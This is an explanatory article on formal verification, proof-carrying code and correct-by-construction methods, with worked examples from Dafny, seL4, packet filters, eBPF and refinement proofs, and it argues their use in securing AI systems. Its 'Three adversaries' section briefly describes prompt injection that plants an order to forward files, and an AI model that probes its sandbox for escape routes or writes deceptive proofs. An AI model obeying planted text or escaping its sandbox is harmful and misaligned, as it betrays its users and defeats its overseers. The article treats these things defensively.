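# Proof-carrying and correct-by-construction code as a defence for AI systems

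## What is a verified program, and which parts of an AI system could be one?

Formal verification uses machine-checked proofs to show that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what it must do. In proof-carrying code, the producer ships a program with a proof that it obeys the receiver's safety rules, and the receiver checks the proof before running the program. In correct-by-construction development, programmers start from the specification and work down to code in steps that each preserve correctness, so they develop the proof alongside the program. Both methods were devised long before large AI models were deployed. They matter for AI because current systems surround a learned model with a great deal of conventional software, and an intruder who takes over that software can copy the model, change its answers or lift its restrictions.

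### A program with one job

Take a function that receives two whole numbers and returns the larger. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, it looks like this:

```
method Max(a: int, b: int) returns (m: int)
  ensures m == a || m == b
  ensures m >= a && m >= b
{
  if a > b { return a; } else { return b; }
}
```

The two lines that begin with "ensures" are the specification, a precise statement in a formal language of what a program must or must not do. The first line requires the result to be one of the two inputs (the double bar means "or"), and the second requires it to be at least as large as each of them. The part in braces is the implementation, the code that runs. The specification leaves open how the function finds its answer, so a programmer could replace the implementation with quite different code without changing the specification.

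The proof follows the two branches of the code. If a is greater than b, the function returns a, which is one of the inputs and at least as large as both. Otherwise, b is at least as large as a and the function returns b, so both lines of the specification hold again. These two cases cover every pair of integers, and the proof doesn't require running the program.

Many specifications also restrict the inputs. The Dafny tutorial has a method that computes x + y and x − y, and its specification requires the first result to be greater than x and the second to be less than x. Dafny rejects the method because y might be zero or negative, and accepts it once the programmer adds the requirement that y be positive. Any code that calls the method must then provably pass a positive y. Most proofs about programs are conditional in this way, showing that the results meet certain conditions if the inputs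 do.

A specification can also be too weak. If Max lost its first "ensures" line, a function that adds the absolute values of a and b would satisfy the rest. Given 3 and 5, it returns 8, which is no smaller than either, so a verifier would be right to accept it. *The Proof*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group that verified the seL4 operating-system kernel, warns that proofs establish exactly what their authors stated, which may not be what the authors meant.

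A tester, by contrast, runs the function on sample inputs and checks the answers. If a function has few enough inputs, a tester can try them all, as the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out. On 8-bit numbers, Max has 65,536 possible pairs, and running them all is as good as a proof. Few programs that anyone worries about are that small. Two 32-bit integers can form 2<sup>64</sup> pairs, and a computer that tried a billion pairs a second would need almost 600 years to test them all. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, made a similar calculation for a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. At some tens of microseconds each, the 2<sup>54</sup> multiplications would take more than 10,000 years. He concluded that tests can reveal bugs but never show that none are left, which is true except for functions small enough to test on every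 input.

Sensible tests can miss a simple mistake. The tutorial for OpenJML, a verifier for Java, includes a function meant to return the largest of four numbers, a, b, c and d. Because of a copying error, one line compares b with c instead of b with d. A careful tester might put the largest number in each position in turn and try (4, 3, 2, 1), (1, 4, 2, 3), (1, 2, 4, 3) and (1, 2, 3, 4). The faulty code correctly returns 4 for all of these, but it returns 3 for (1, 3, 2, 4). OpenJML rejects the code without running it, and its error message gives the faulty line and the clause of the specification that fails there.

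A verified program still needs testing. The developers of seL4 run hundreds of tests on every change. Some cover parts of the kernel that the proof assumes are correct, and others check whether the specification describes what the developers intended.

### Who checks the proof, and what else has to work

Anyone can check the argument for Max by reading it, but proofs about real software are far too long for that, so people use a program to check them. A proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle, is software in which people or AI systems write proofs. Its proof checker accepts or rejects each finished proof, and designers keep the checker small because everything else depends on it. The method used to find a proof can be unreliable, since a bad proof fails the check. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare this to cryptography, where one party produces a certificate and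 the other only needs to verify it, regardless of who or what produced it. According to Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a user who rechecks a proof independently must trust the checker's source code but not the rest of Lean.

The checker establishes only that this proof supports this statement. The Lean reference manual separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means. Someone has to read the theorem to determine its meaning.

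For Max to return the larger number on an actual machine, the compiler, which translates the program into machine instructions, must also preserve its meaning, and the processor must carry out those instructions correctly. The trusted computing base is everything that must work as assumed for a guarantee to hold, including what no proof covers. The official US definition, in NIST's *trusted computing base (TCB)*, is similar. It covers all the hardware, firmware and software mechanisms that together enforce a security policy. "Trusted" is slightly misleading, because it means that the guarantee fails if the component fails, whether or not anybody has good reason to trust the component.

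### Which property did they verify?

A vendor who calls a product "verified" may have any of several properties in mind, and some of them are much weaker than others.

Memory safety means that a program reads and writes only the memory it is allowed to use. A function that searches a list for its largest element violates memory safety if it reads one place past the end. Attackers often exploit memory errors, because making a program write outside its own area may let them plant instructions there. Functional correctness, which the Max proof establishes, means that the program does what the specification requires on every input the specification covers. A version of Max that always returns its first input is memory-safe but functionally incorrect. *Formally Verifying Industry Cryptography* (2022) explains why engineers who verify encryption code want both properties. A memory error might let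 an attacker run an exploit on the device, while a functional error might mean that the program encrypts badly and leaves messages open to attack.

Security properties concern who can change data, block access to resources or learn information. The seL4 proofs cover integrity (an application cannot modify data without authorisation), availability (it cannot interfere with other applications' access to resources) and confidentiality (it cannot learn other applications' information without permission). No single run of a program can show that confidentiality holds. One common definition compares two runs that differ only in the secret and requires that an observer see the same thing in both.

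A full proof of functional correctness also establishes memory safety. seL4's *What the Proof Implies* lists the absence of buffer overflows and pointer errors as by-products of the main theorem. Confidentiality does not follow in the same way. For example, a password check that compares characters from left to right and stops at the first mismatch gives the right answer on every input, but the time it takes reveals how much of a guess was correct. This is a side channel, a route by which information leaks through timing, power use or shared hardware state instead of through a program's outputs. Paul Kocher showed that attackers can work out a device's secret keys from side-channel measurements. The newsletter essay *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Verification Part 3* uses his discovery to illustrate that programmers may not know every property they should ask for. Even an explicit proof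 of confidentiality can leave side channels open. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* states that the kernel's proof does not cover timing channels.

### The parts of a deployed AI system

An agent is an AI model connected to tools it can use to act, such as a command line, files or a network. The table lists an agent's parts and shows whether a programmer could write down what each part must do.

| Part | What it is | Can someone specify it? |
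|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers, often billions of them, that training produces and that determine the model's answers | Not the answers. The handling of the file, yes: the server must load exactly the weights that the developer released |
| Training software | Programs that adjust the weights to fit data | Yes, as an algorithm. Whether the algorithm produces a well-behaved model is another matter |
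| Inference software | Programs that load the weights and compute replies, usually for many users at once | Yes: the arithmetic must match the model's definition, and one user's text must not reach another |
| Drivers and chips | The software that controls the processors, and the processors themselves | Yes for drivers and chip designs. A physical chip can still break |
| Agent program | The program that sends text to the model, reads the reply and carries out the actions requested in it | Yes: no action may run before a permission check |
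| Sandbox | The closed-off environment in which the agent's commands run | Yes: commands may touch only listed files and connections |
| Tools | Command line, browser, database client and so on | It varies. A calculator is easy, a web browser very hard |
| Network services | Programs on other machines that the agent can reach | Often, but other people own and change them |

The weights are the only part of an AI system that cannot be verified at all, because nobody has a formal statement of what a good answer is. The rest is ordinary software and hardware, but it can be large, and most of the parts that someone could specify have not yet been verified. Galois, a company that does verification commercially, says on its *formal methods* page that verifying an entire large system is untenable and recommends picking out the critical components.

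Encryption code is one of the more promising candidates. In *Formal Methods at Scale*, Dodds, Launchbury and Magill report that Galois verified cryptographic algorithms in s2n, a library that Amazon Web Services uses to protect network traffic for hundreds of millions of people. A computer reruns the proofs whenever the code changes. They attribute part of the success to public standards that already define clearly what such algorithms must compute. Even so, *Formally Verifying Industry Cryptography* reports that verifying two algorithms in an Amazon library took experienced specialists about nine person-months. Agent programs have no such public standard, so anyone who wants to verify one must first decide what it should do.

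### Three adversaries

An outsider could attack the software, for example by sending the inference server a malformed request that overflows a buffer and gives the attacker control of the machine that holds the weights. A proof can rule out whole classes of flaw in the parts of the software it covers, including flaws that no attacker has thought to look for, as long as its assumptions hold.

An outsider can also attack by feeding the model hostile text, which is known as prompt injection. An agent that reads web pages and email reads text written by strangers, and the model may treat a planted sentence ("forward these files to the following address") as an order from its user. This can happen even when every program involved works as designed. A proof cannot stop the model from making this mistake, but it can show that the agent program refuses forbidden actions no matter what the model requests.

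The model itself may also act against its limits, for instance by searching for a flaw in its sandbox. A proof can show that the sandbox blocks every escape route the specification describes, but it does not protect against harm the model does through actions the rules allow.

A sandbox proof of this sort has to hold for every possible output of the model, so it doesn't matter whether a stranger's text or the model's own tendencies produced the output. The seL4 developers similarly argue that if engineers set up a conventional software system correctly, large untrusted programs can run on the kernel next to critical ones without disturbing them. A misbehaving model raises a further difficulty, since it may have written both the code and the proof. Lean's reference manual classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones and lists "unaligned AI" among the high-risk cases that call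 for the strictest checking procedure.

### The 2015 research priorities

Program verification entered the AI safety agenda with *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016). *AI Magazine* first printed the paper in 2015, and it served as the basis for an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures. The paper divides technical work on robust AI into verification (building the system right), validity (building the right system), security and control. As examples of verification, it cites the seL4 microkernel and HACMS, a US military research programme on high-assurance software, and it proposes building AI systems on verified foundations of this kind. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark also hoped that engineers could verify the design of an AI system itself by combining guarantees about its components.

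They wrote that a theorem about an agent has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ", and acknowledged that the assumptions may be false of the real world or the requirements may be the wrong ones. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner told to collect as much dirt as possible can empty its container onto the floor and start again. They expected verified low-level software to reduce security flaws like Heartbleed, a notorious bug in a widely used encryption library, but not to eliminate every flaw. For the longer term, they asked for research on "containers" for AI systems that might behave badly, and on defence against attacks from "within" a system. A decade later, *Expert Survey* (2025) asked specialists to rank research on AI reliability and security. The first category in its list was "theoretical foundations and provable safety",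 which included formal verification of AI systems.

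## How does proof-carrying code make untrusted code safe to run?

Operating systems often have to run small programs that somebody else wrote. A network monitor may install a packet filter, a routine that looks at each incoming packet and decides whether the monitor should receive it. The filter runs fastest inside the kernel, where a stray write can crash the machine or give an attacker control of it. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) proposed that the filter's author should prove the filter safe and that the kernel should check the proof once, before the first run. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) described the same mechanism for any host that receives programs from an untrusted source.

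### The exchange between producer and receiver

The receiver first publishes a safety policy. The policy contains a precondition, which is what the receiver guarantees about registers and memory when it calls the code. It also contains a procedure for computing a verification condition from machine code, and the axioms and inference rules that a proof may use. It can include a postcondition, which is a requirement on the state when the code finishes. The designer of the receiving system writes the policy once for a given kind of program, and every producer follows it.

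Necula and Lee defined safety using an imaginary version of the DEC Alpha processor. It executes instructions as the real chip does, except that it checks every address before reading or writing there, and gets stuck if the policy forbids the access. A program is safe if it never gets stuck. The real Alpha makes no such checks, so the proof has to show that none of them could fail. If it does, the two machines behave identically on that program, and the kernel can safely run it on the real one.

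The producer compiles the program to machine code, computes the verification condition, finds a proof of it and ships the code and proof in one file. The receiver extracts the machine code and recomputes the verification condition. Security depends on this step, because a hostile producer could otherwise enclose a valid proof of some harmless formula. The proof checker then tests whether the enclosed proof establishes the recomputed condition. If it does, the code runs at full speed without further checks.

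Necula and Lee wrote their proofs in the Edinburgh Logical Framework, a notation that represents each formula as a type and each proof as an expression. A proof is valid if its expression has the type that represents the formula being proved. Their checker was about five pages of C, and they suggested that programmers who distrusted it could easily write their own.

### Reading one element of an array

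Suppose the kernel calls a piece of code with the address of an array in register r1, the array's length in bytes in r2, and the position of the wanted element, also in bytes, in r3. Each element takes up eight bytes. The precondition, adapted from the one that Necula and Lee wrote for packet filters, is:

```
r3 is a multiple of 8, and
for every i: if 0 <= i < r2 and i is a multiple of 8,
             then readable(r1 + i)
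```

The code, in simplified machine language, is:

```
1   if r3 >= r2, jump to 4
2   r4 := r1 + r3
3   r0 := memory[r4]
4   return
```

Line 1 is the bounds test. The precondition puts no upper limit on r3, so the caller may request an element past the end of the array.

The receiver computes the verification condition by working backwards from the last instruction, finding what must hold at each line for the rest of the run to be safe.

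- At line 4 nothing can go wrong, so the condition is simply "true".
- Line 3 reads the address in r4, so the condition is readable(r4).
- Line 2 puts r1 + r3 into r4. Substituting that for r4 gives readable(r1 + r3).
- Line 1 can go two ways. If r3 is at least r2, the program jumps to line 4, where the condition is "true". Otherwise it continues to line 2. The combined condition is: if r3 < r2, then readable(r1 + r3).

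The complete verification condition adds the precondition and covers every starting state:

```
for all values of r1, r2, r3 and memory:
  if the precondition holds,
  then (if r3 < r2, then readable(r1 + r3))
```

The proof assumes the precondition and r3 < r2. Registers hold whole numbers from 0 to 2<sup>64</sup> − 1, so r3 is at least 0, and by the precondition it is a multiple of 8. It therefore meets all the requirements on i in the second part of the precondition, so substituting r3 for i gives readable(r1 + r3), which is what had to be proved. In a real file, each of these steps applies a named rule, and the checker goes through them one by one.

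Deleting line 1 changes the verification condition to "if the precondition holds, then readable(r1 + r3)", with no mention of r3 < r2. That formula isn't valid. If r2 and r3 are both 64, the precondition holds, but it guarantees only that the elements at positions 0 to 56 are readable. As long as the axioms are sound, the formula has no proof, and the old proof doesn't help because it relied on the assumption that r3 < r2. The kernel rejects the file without running any of its instructions.

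Some reads need no bounds test. An Ethernet packet is at least 64 bytes long, and the precondition for packet filters includes that fact. A filter that always reads the element at position 8 can do so without a test, because 8 < 64 ≤ r2, where r2 is the packet length.

### Altered files

An attacker might intercept the file and edit it. If they weaken the bounds test, the receiver computes a different verification condition, which the enclosed proof does not prove. If they edit the proof, it will normally either be invalid or prove something else, and the kernel rejects the file in both cases. If they change the code and proof together so that the new proof is valid for the new code, the new code also obeys the policy.

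Some edits pass the kernel's check. If the attacker changes line 3 to put the element in r5 instead of r0, the verification condition stays the same, since it concerns only which addresses the program reads. The kernel accepts the file, and the code is still memory-safe, but the caller gets the wrong answer. When Necula and Lee call their files tamper-proof, they mean that the receiver either detects a change or can tolerate it under the policy.

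A digital signature would catch this edit, and Necula and Lee expected signatures to be quicker to check than proofs. But a signature shows only where a program came from, and its author can sign an unsafe program. A user who needs to receive one particular filter, and needs it to be safe, would want both a signature and a proof.

### The packet-filter experiment

Necula and Lee wrote four packet filters by hand in Alpha assembly language. Their policy let a filter read the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, and write only to the scratch area. It also required all jumps to go forward, which guarantees that a filter finishes.

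| What the filter accepts | Instructions | File size (bytes) | Time to check the proof (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. A theorem prover that Necula and Lee describe as a toy found each proof in 5 to 10 seconds, although at first a programmer sometimes had to supply a fact about arithmetic.

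They then ran the filters on a recording of 200,000 packets from a busy network at Carnegie Mellon University, alongside filters that did the same job by other means. The BSD Packet Filter, then the standard approach, interprets a filter written in a restricted language and checks its memory accesses as it runs. It was about ten times slower than the proof-carrying filters. Software fault isolation, which inserts extra instructions to keep memory accesses inside a permitted region, came closest, but the proof-carrying filters were still about 25% faster. Filters written in Modula-3, a memory-safe programming language, were also slower, partly because Modula-3's type system cannot express that packets are at least 64 bytes long, so the compiler kept bounds checks that the proofs had made unnecessary.

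The comparison with software fault isolation is the most informative of the three, because Necula and Lee added the run-time checks to the same hand-written code. The other two comparisons also reflect the difference between hand-tuned assembly and interpreted or compiled programs. Checking a proof takes time up front, but the TCP filter ran fast enough to make up for it after 1,200 packets compared with the BSD filter and after 28,000 compared with software fault isolation. At the network's rate of a thousand packets a second, that took about one second and half a minute, respectively.

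None of the four filters contained a loop, which made the proofs much easier. To handle a loop, the producer must supply a loop invariant, a statement that holds every time the program reaches the same point. Necula and Lee tried this with a 39-instruction checksum routine. It ran twice as fast as the kernel's own C version, and its proof took 3.6 milliseconds to check. But they had to write the invariant by hand, which they named as the main obstacle to producing proofs automatically. They also warned that proofs could in principle grow exponentially with the size of the program, though theirs had not.

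### When the rules themselves are wrong

Proofs about packet filters need only rules about arithmetic and addresses. For larger programs, developers of proof-carrying code turned to typing rules. Under one rule that Necula used, if x points to a pair of values of types A and B, then memory holds an A at address x and a B at the next address. With a set of such rules, a compiler can turn the types in a source program into a proof about machine code. Colby, Lee and Necula (2000) presented such a system for Java, which compiled Java bytecode to native x86 code and attached a proof that the result obeyed Java's typing rules.

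The receiver has to trust those rules and the program that computes the verification condition. Appel (2001), in *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, pointed out that this was a lot to trust. The condition generator made by the company Cedilla Systems had 23,000 lines of C, and a bug in it would lead the producer to prove, and the receiver to check, the wrong formula. The designers of the typing rules had proved them sound on paper, if at all, and often for a simplified version of the real system.

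The worry was justified. In *A Type-Preserving Compiler Infrastructure*, League (2002) reported a faulty axiom in Special J, Cedilla's Java system, that had gone undetected for more than three years, and called it a major security hole. He used a method call as an example of what can go wrong. In compiled Java, an object contains a pointer to a table of its methods, and a program calls a method by fetching it from the table and passing it the object. *Typed compilation of objects* (League, 2003) explains that this is safe only if the program passes the same object from which it fetched the method, or another object of the same run-time class.

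Suppose objects of one class store the address of an array in their first field, and the class has a method that writes the number 42 into that array. Objects of another class store an ordinary integer in the same place. If a program fetches the method from an object of the first class and calls it on an object of the second, the method treats the integer as an address. An attacker who chooses the integer can therefore choose where in memory the method writes 42. If the axioms allow such a call, even a proof checker that works correctly can approve the program.

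Appel's remedy was to take the typing rules and the condition generator out of the trusted computing base. In foundational proof-carrying code, the receiver's policy contains general-purpose logic, a few axioms of arithmetic and a definition of what each machine instruction does to the registers r and the memory m. The definition is deliberately incomplete. A load instruction, for instance, has a next state only if the address is readable:

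```
r'(i) = m(r(j) + c)   and   readable(r(j) + c)
and every other register, and all of memory, stays the same
```

Here r' stands for the registers after the instruction, which loads register i from the address c places beyond the one in register j. If the address is not readable, the machine has nowhere to go. Appel could then define safety in one line, writing ↦ for a single step and ↦* for any number of steps:

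```
safe-state(r, m)  =  for all r', m':
    if (r, m) ↦* (r', m'), then there are r'', m''
    such that (r', m') ↦ (r'', m'')
```

A state is safe if every state that the machine can reach from it has a next state. A program is safe if it always starts in a safe state, wherever in memory the receiver loads it. Producers can still use typing rules, but they must prove each one as a lemma from the definitions of the instructions. A rule that allowed the bad method call could not be proved, because it is false. Producers can also introduce new type systems, because the receiver isn't committed to any.

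*A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (Appel, Michael and colleagues, 2003) describes a receiver's side built for Sun's Sparc processor, with a trusted computing base of 2,668 lines, compared with 36,000 for Special J. The paper cites a finding that early web browsers with Java averaged one security bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate, which is only a rough guide to other software, Special J's trusted base would have had about twelve such bugs and the new checker's about one. Only 803 of the 2,668 lines were program code. The rest were axioms and definitions, and the largest share of those described what Sparc instructions do. A mistake there would still make every proof worthless, so the foundational approach reduces what people must read and trust but doesn't eliminate it.

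It also makes proofs much harder to produce. According to Princeton University's *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, a history of the project, the group took from 1999 to 2005 to assemble all the parts needed for programs in one language, Standard ML, on one processor. The mathematical methods it developed went into later tools for verifying programs, such as Iris and VST.

### Java and Linux check code without a full proof

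The two best-known systems for screening untrusted code leave most of the reasoning to the receiver. A Java virtual machine, the program that runs Java bytecode, verifies the bytecode when loading it. It works out what type of value each variable and temporary slot holds at every instruction, and rejects code that would, for example, use an integer as a reference to an object. Where two paths through the code meet, the types must agree. Modern class files include a table of the expected types at these points, which works like a very small piece of proof because the virtual machine only has to confirm the types.

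Necula and Lee noted that bytecode types cannot express that an index lies within an array. Java therefore checks the bounds of every array access at run time and raises an error if the check fails, although a compiler may remove checks it can show are redundant. In the array example, a Java programmer could delete line 1 and the program would still be memory-safe, because the virtual machine makes the same check.

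Linux faces the same problem that Necula and Lee started from. Users can load small programs into its kernel, written in eBPF, a much extended descendant of the BSD packet-filter language. Before a program runs, a verifier in the kernel follows the paths through it and records whether each register holds a number or a pointer, and the smallest and largest values it could have. Suppose a program reads eight bytes from a 64-byte array. If it skips the read whenever the starting position exceeds 56, the verifier records a range of 0 to 56 on the path that does the read, so the read stays inside the array. Without that check, the range has no useful upper limit and the verifier rejects the program.

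This spares the programmer from writing proofs, but the verifier can only use arguments that its developers built into it. If the length of the array is in a register whose value the verifier cannot bound, comparing the position with that register gives no numerical limit on the position. The verifier then rejects a safe program, and the programmer has to rewrite it or add a redundant test. A producer of proof-carrying code could send the missing argument instead. The verifier also rejects programs that take too long to analyse.

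The trade-off also affects the size of the trusted computing base. Every improvement to the eBPF verifier's reasoning adds trusted code to the kernel, and mistakes in how the verifier tracked ranges have let attackers take over machines. Another flaw in the verifier was reported in 2026. With proof-carrying code, the complex reasoning happens in the producer's theorem prover, which the receiver does not have to trust.

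### An AI system as the producer

Necula and Lee wanted to convince "even the most suspicious kernel" that code is safe to run, and their scheme doesn't depend on the producer's honesty or competence. It therefore suits code written by an AI system. Khachaturov's Cambridge lecture *Reliable Software and Security Engineering with Unreliable Tools* (2026) presents proof-carrying code as a new paradigm for AI-generated software. The user supplies a formal specification, the AI system generates code and a proof, and the compiler checks the proof.

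Khachaturov also observes that AI systems produce code almost instantly while people's capacity to review it stays the same, so reviewers skim. A proof checker that needs a few milliseconds doesn't have this problem. The scheme suits AI in another way, because the producer does nearly all the hard work, including the loop invariants that Necula and Lee had to write by hand. If the rules are faulty, however, an AI system that keeps trying proofs until one passes may hit on an unsound axiom like the one in Special J, even by chance.

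In the 1996 scheme, the kernel's designer wrote one policy that covered every filter. In Khachaturov's version, the user needs a specification for each program, and Khachaturov warns that usability, performance and security against unknown attacks are difficult or impossible to formalise. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes attaching proofs to AI agents' actions, and notes that such a proof would not show that the specification was the right one.

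Even the packet-filter policy, which is about as simple as a useful policy can be, fails to rule out a good deal of harmful behaviour. Its postcondition was just "true", so a filter could return any answer. A filter that hid every packet from a particular attacker's machine would have passed the check, and a security monitor that relied on it would have missed that traffic. The kernel's designer could add a postcondition that says which packets a filter must accept, but only if somebody had thought of that attack first. Necula and Lee also left timing and the processor's cache out of their model of the Alpha, because a complete description would have been too complex to trust. A filter could therefore leak a secret through its running time and still satisfy the policy.

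## How is software built to be correct from the start?

The packet-filter policy restricted only which memory a program could access, and a toy theorem prover could find the proofs. Proving that a program does everything its specification requires is much harder, especially if its programmers wrote it without planning for a proof. Correct-by-construction development avoids this problem by having programmers consider what the proof requires as they write the code.

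### From small steps to the B method

Dijkstra proposed building programs to be correct from the start in *A Constructive Approach to the Problem of Program Correctness* (1968). He wanted to control how programmers produce programs so that the result would be correct *a priori*, instead of taking a given program and trying to establish its correctness afterwards. His *Notes on Structured Programming* applied this approach to small problems such as printing the first 1,000 prime numbers. The blogger egdaylight describes the method as deciding as little as possible at each step, so that each step is obviously correct.

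Programmers still needed a way to verify steps that weren't obvious. According to *Correct by construction* (2018), the only method then available for structured programs was Tony Hoare's, and people found it difficult to use in practice. Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, offered a calculus for deriving a program from the result it should achieve. Take the Max function, which must set m to one of a and b, and to a value at least as large as both. Setting m to a achieves this exactly when a ≥ b, and setting m to b achieves it exactly when b ≥ a. Each condition becomes a guard on its assignment:

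```
if a >= b -> m := a
[] b >= a -> m := b
fi
```

The program may take any branch whose guard is true. At least one guard is always true, so the program always produces a result, and the result is correct because the guards came from the specification. When a equals b, both guards are true and the program may take either branch.

The French computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial turned this approach into an industrial method called B. Engineers first describe a component as an abstract machine with a state and some operations. They then replace it, step by step, with more concrete machines, until a tool can translate the last one into ordinary code. At each step, the tool generates the formulas that must be true for the new machine to be a faithful replacement, and the engineers prove them with help from an automatic prover. The best-known result is the safety-critical software of Paris's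 driverless metro line 14, which opened in 1998 with about 86,000 lines of Ada developed this way.

### From a set to a sorted array

Each of these replacements is a refinement. A behaviour of a program is a sequence of calls to it, together with the results it returns. A concrete program C refines an abstract program A if every behaviour of C is also a behaviour of A:

```
behaviours(C) ⊆ behaviours(A)
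```

C may make choices that A leaves open, but it may not do anything that A rules out. A program that hangs forever would trivially pass this test, so refinement methods usually also require C to finish without crashing whenever A guarantees a result.

Suppose a program that sits between an AI agent and the network keeps a set S of up to 100 blocked addresses, each stored as a number. The abstract description is:

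```
start:       S = {}
add(x):      requires x in S, or S has fewer than 100 members
             S := S ∪ {x}
blocked(x):  returns true if x is in S, otherwise false
sample():    requires S not empty
             returns some member of S
```

An administrator might use sample to spot-check the list, and the description leaves open which address it returns.

In the first refinement step, the programmer replaces S with an array a, which has places numbered 0 to 99, and a counter n of how many places are in use. A relation R connects the two descriptions:

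```
S = {a[0], ..., a[n-1]}
a[0] < a[1] < ... < a[n-1]
0 <= n <= 100
```

The usual proof technique is forward simulation, which Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, also used for their operating-system kernel. The programmer proves that R holds at the start. They also prove that, whenever R holds and the concrete program takes a step, the abstract program can take a matching step with the same result, after which R holds again. Here that means four obligations:

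- **start:** The code sets n to 0. The array then holds no addresses, which matches the empty set, and there is nothing to be out of order.
- **add(x):** The code finds the first position p whose element is at least x, or uses p = n if there is none. If x is already at p, the code changes nothing, which is right because S ∪ {x} is just S. Otherwise it moves the elements from p onwards up one place, puts x at p and adds 1 to n. The array now holds S ∪ {x}, and it's still in order because everything before x is smaller and everything after it is larger. The code must also stay inside the array. No address occurs twice, so n is the number of members of S. Since x is new, the "requires" line guarantees that this number is below 100, and the highest place the code writes to is a[n], which is at most a[99].
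- **blocked(x):** The code looks through the first n places for x. By R, it finds x exactly when x is in S.
- **sample():** The code returns a[0]. S isn't empty, so a[0] is one of its members. The abstract version could return any member and the code always returns the smallest, which refinement allows.

In the second step, the programmer replaces the slow search in blocked with a binary search, which halves the range at each turn:

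```
lo := 0; hi := n
while lo < hi:
    mid := lo + (hi - lo) / 2      (rounded down)
    if a[mid] < x:  lo := mid + 1
    else:           hi := mid
return lo < n and a[lo] = x
```

The proof must show that both searches give the same answer. The loop invariant is that 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi ≤ n, every element before position lo is less than x, and every element from hi onwards is at least x. It holds at first because there are no elements before lo or from hi onwards. Each iteration preserves it because the array is sorted. If a[mid] is less than x, so is every element before it. Otherwise, a[mid] and every element after it are at least x. The range shrinks each time, so the loop ends, with lo equal to hi. If x is in the array, it must then be at position lo.

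Refinements chain together, so the final program refines the original set, and anyone reasoning about the network program can think about S and ignore the array. A failed proof obligation can also reveal a bug. If add put each new address at the end of the array, its proof would fail because R requires ascending order. After someone added 5 and then 3, the array would hold 5, 3, and the binary search would wrongly report that 3 is not blocked.

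### Writing the proof before, with or after the code

The US National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) describes generating code from a formal model as one of three ways to keep the model and the program consistent. This is roughly how the B method works. The proof then covers every refinement step, but programmers must work in the method's own notation and trust the tool that does the final translation.

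Programmers can also write the code and the proof together, in a language designed for this, such as SPARK, Dafny, F* or Verus. They add contracts like the "ensures" lines of Max, and loop invariants where needed. A tool computes the verification conditions and passes them to an automatic solver. If the solver fails, the programmer fixes the code, corrects the contract or supplies an intermediate fact. SPARK is a subset of Ada and Verus works on Rust programs, while Dafny and F* are separate languages that compile to others.

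The largest example may be iFACTS, a system for air traffic controllers in the United Kingdom that went live in 2011 with 250,000 lines of SPARK. At the time, SPARK had no pointers and no dynamic memory allocation. With these limits, the developers could prove that the program would never run out of memory, but they had to fix the maximum number of aircraft in advance. The tools proved more than 150,000 verification conditions automatically in about three hours. In 2024, Amazon Web Services used Dafny to replace the program that decides who may access its customers' data and machines. That program runs more than a billion times a second. The new version compiles to Java that engineers can read and debug without knowing Dafny.

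The National Academies report that with automatic solvers, renaming a variable or reordering some definitions can break a proof that previously succeeded, which adds to maintenance costs.

Finally, engineers can prove finished code correct, as Galois did for encryption routines in s2n. This lets programmers keep their language and habits, but the National Academies warn that formal methods are hard to apply to software that wasn't designed with them in mind. A function may depend on an undocumented fact about a data structure that many other functions change. Somebody then has to identify that fact and prove that none of the other functions breaks it.

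### A certification authority for smart cards

The British company Praxis Critical Systems combined several of these techniques when it built a certification authority, a system that issues the digital certificates MULTOS smart cards rely on. Anthony Hall and Roderick Chapman described the project in *IEEE Software* in 2002. The team specified what the system should do in Z, a formal notation based on set theory, and used another notation, CSP, to check that the system's parallel processes could not deadlock. They wrote the security-critical core in SPARK and most of the rest in ordinary Ada and C++.

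The system had about 100,000 lines of code. The team produced 28 lines per person per day, counting all the work from requirements to testing and management. In the first year after delivery, the customer found four faults, or 0.04 per thousand lines. Hall's *Correctness by Construction* gives similar figures for the method in general, with fewer than 0.1 defects per thousand lines at up to about 30 lines a day.

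These are the developers' own numbers, and they count only faults that somebody noticed. Praxis also didn't prove the whole system correct. The results are good evidence for the whole development method, including careful requirements and precise specification, but they can't show how much of the benefit came from proof.

### The seL4 kernel

Klein and colleagues verified a much stronger claim about a smaller program, the seL4 microkernel. A microkernel is an operating-system kernel that provides only basics such as memory protection, scheduling and messages between programs. They connected three descriptions of seL4 by refinement.

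| Part | Lines | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification: what each system call does | 4,900 | 4 person-months |
| Executable specification: how the kernel does it | 5,700 in Haskell, 13,000 once translated into Isabelle | 2 person-years for the Haskell version, 3 person-months for translation |
| C code | 8,700 | 2 person-months |
| Proof that the executable specification refines the abstract one | 110,000 | 8 person-years |
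| Proof that the C code refines the executable specification | 55,000 | Just under 3 person-years |

The scheduler illustrates how the layers differ. In the abstract specification, the scheduler may pick any thread that is ready to run, or the idle thread. The executable specification specifies a search through queues in priority order, and the C code implements those queues with arrays and pointers.

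The two proofs together give the main theorem, that the C code refines the abstract specification. The specification therefore allows everything the code can do, provided that the compiler, the hardware and some unverified start-up and assembly code work as assumed. Trustworthy Systems counts 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C as verified. The theorem also implies that the kernel never crashes and that every system call eventually returns. Klein and colleagues assumed that programs running on the kernel can change anything they have access to in any way, so the theorem holds even if those programs are faulty or malicious.

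The team proved more than 150 invariants, which took about 80% of the effort in the first refinement. For example, if a program holds the right to reply to a thread, that thread must be waiting for a reply. Every kernel operation has to preserve every invariant, even ones that seem unrelated to it.

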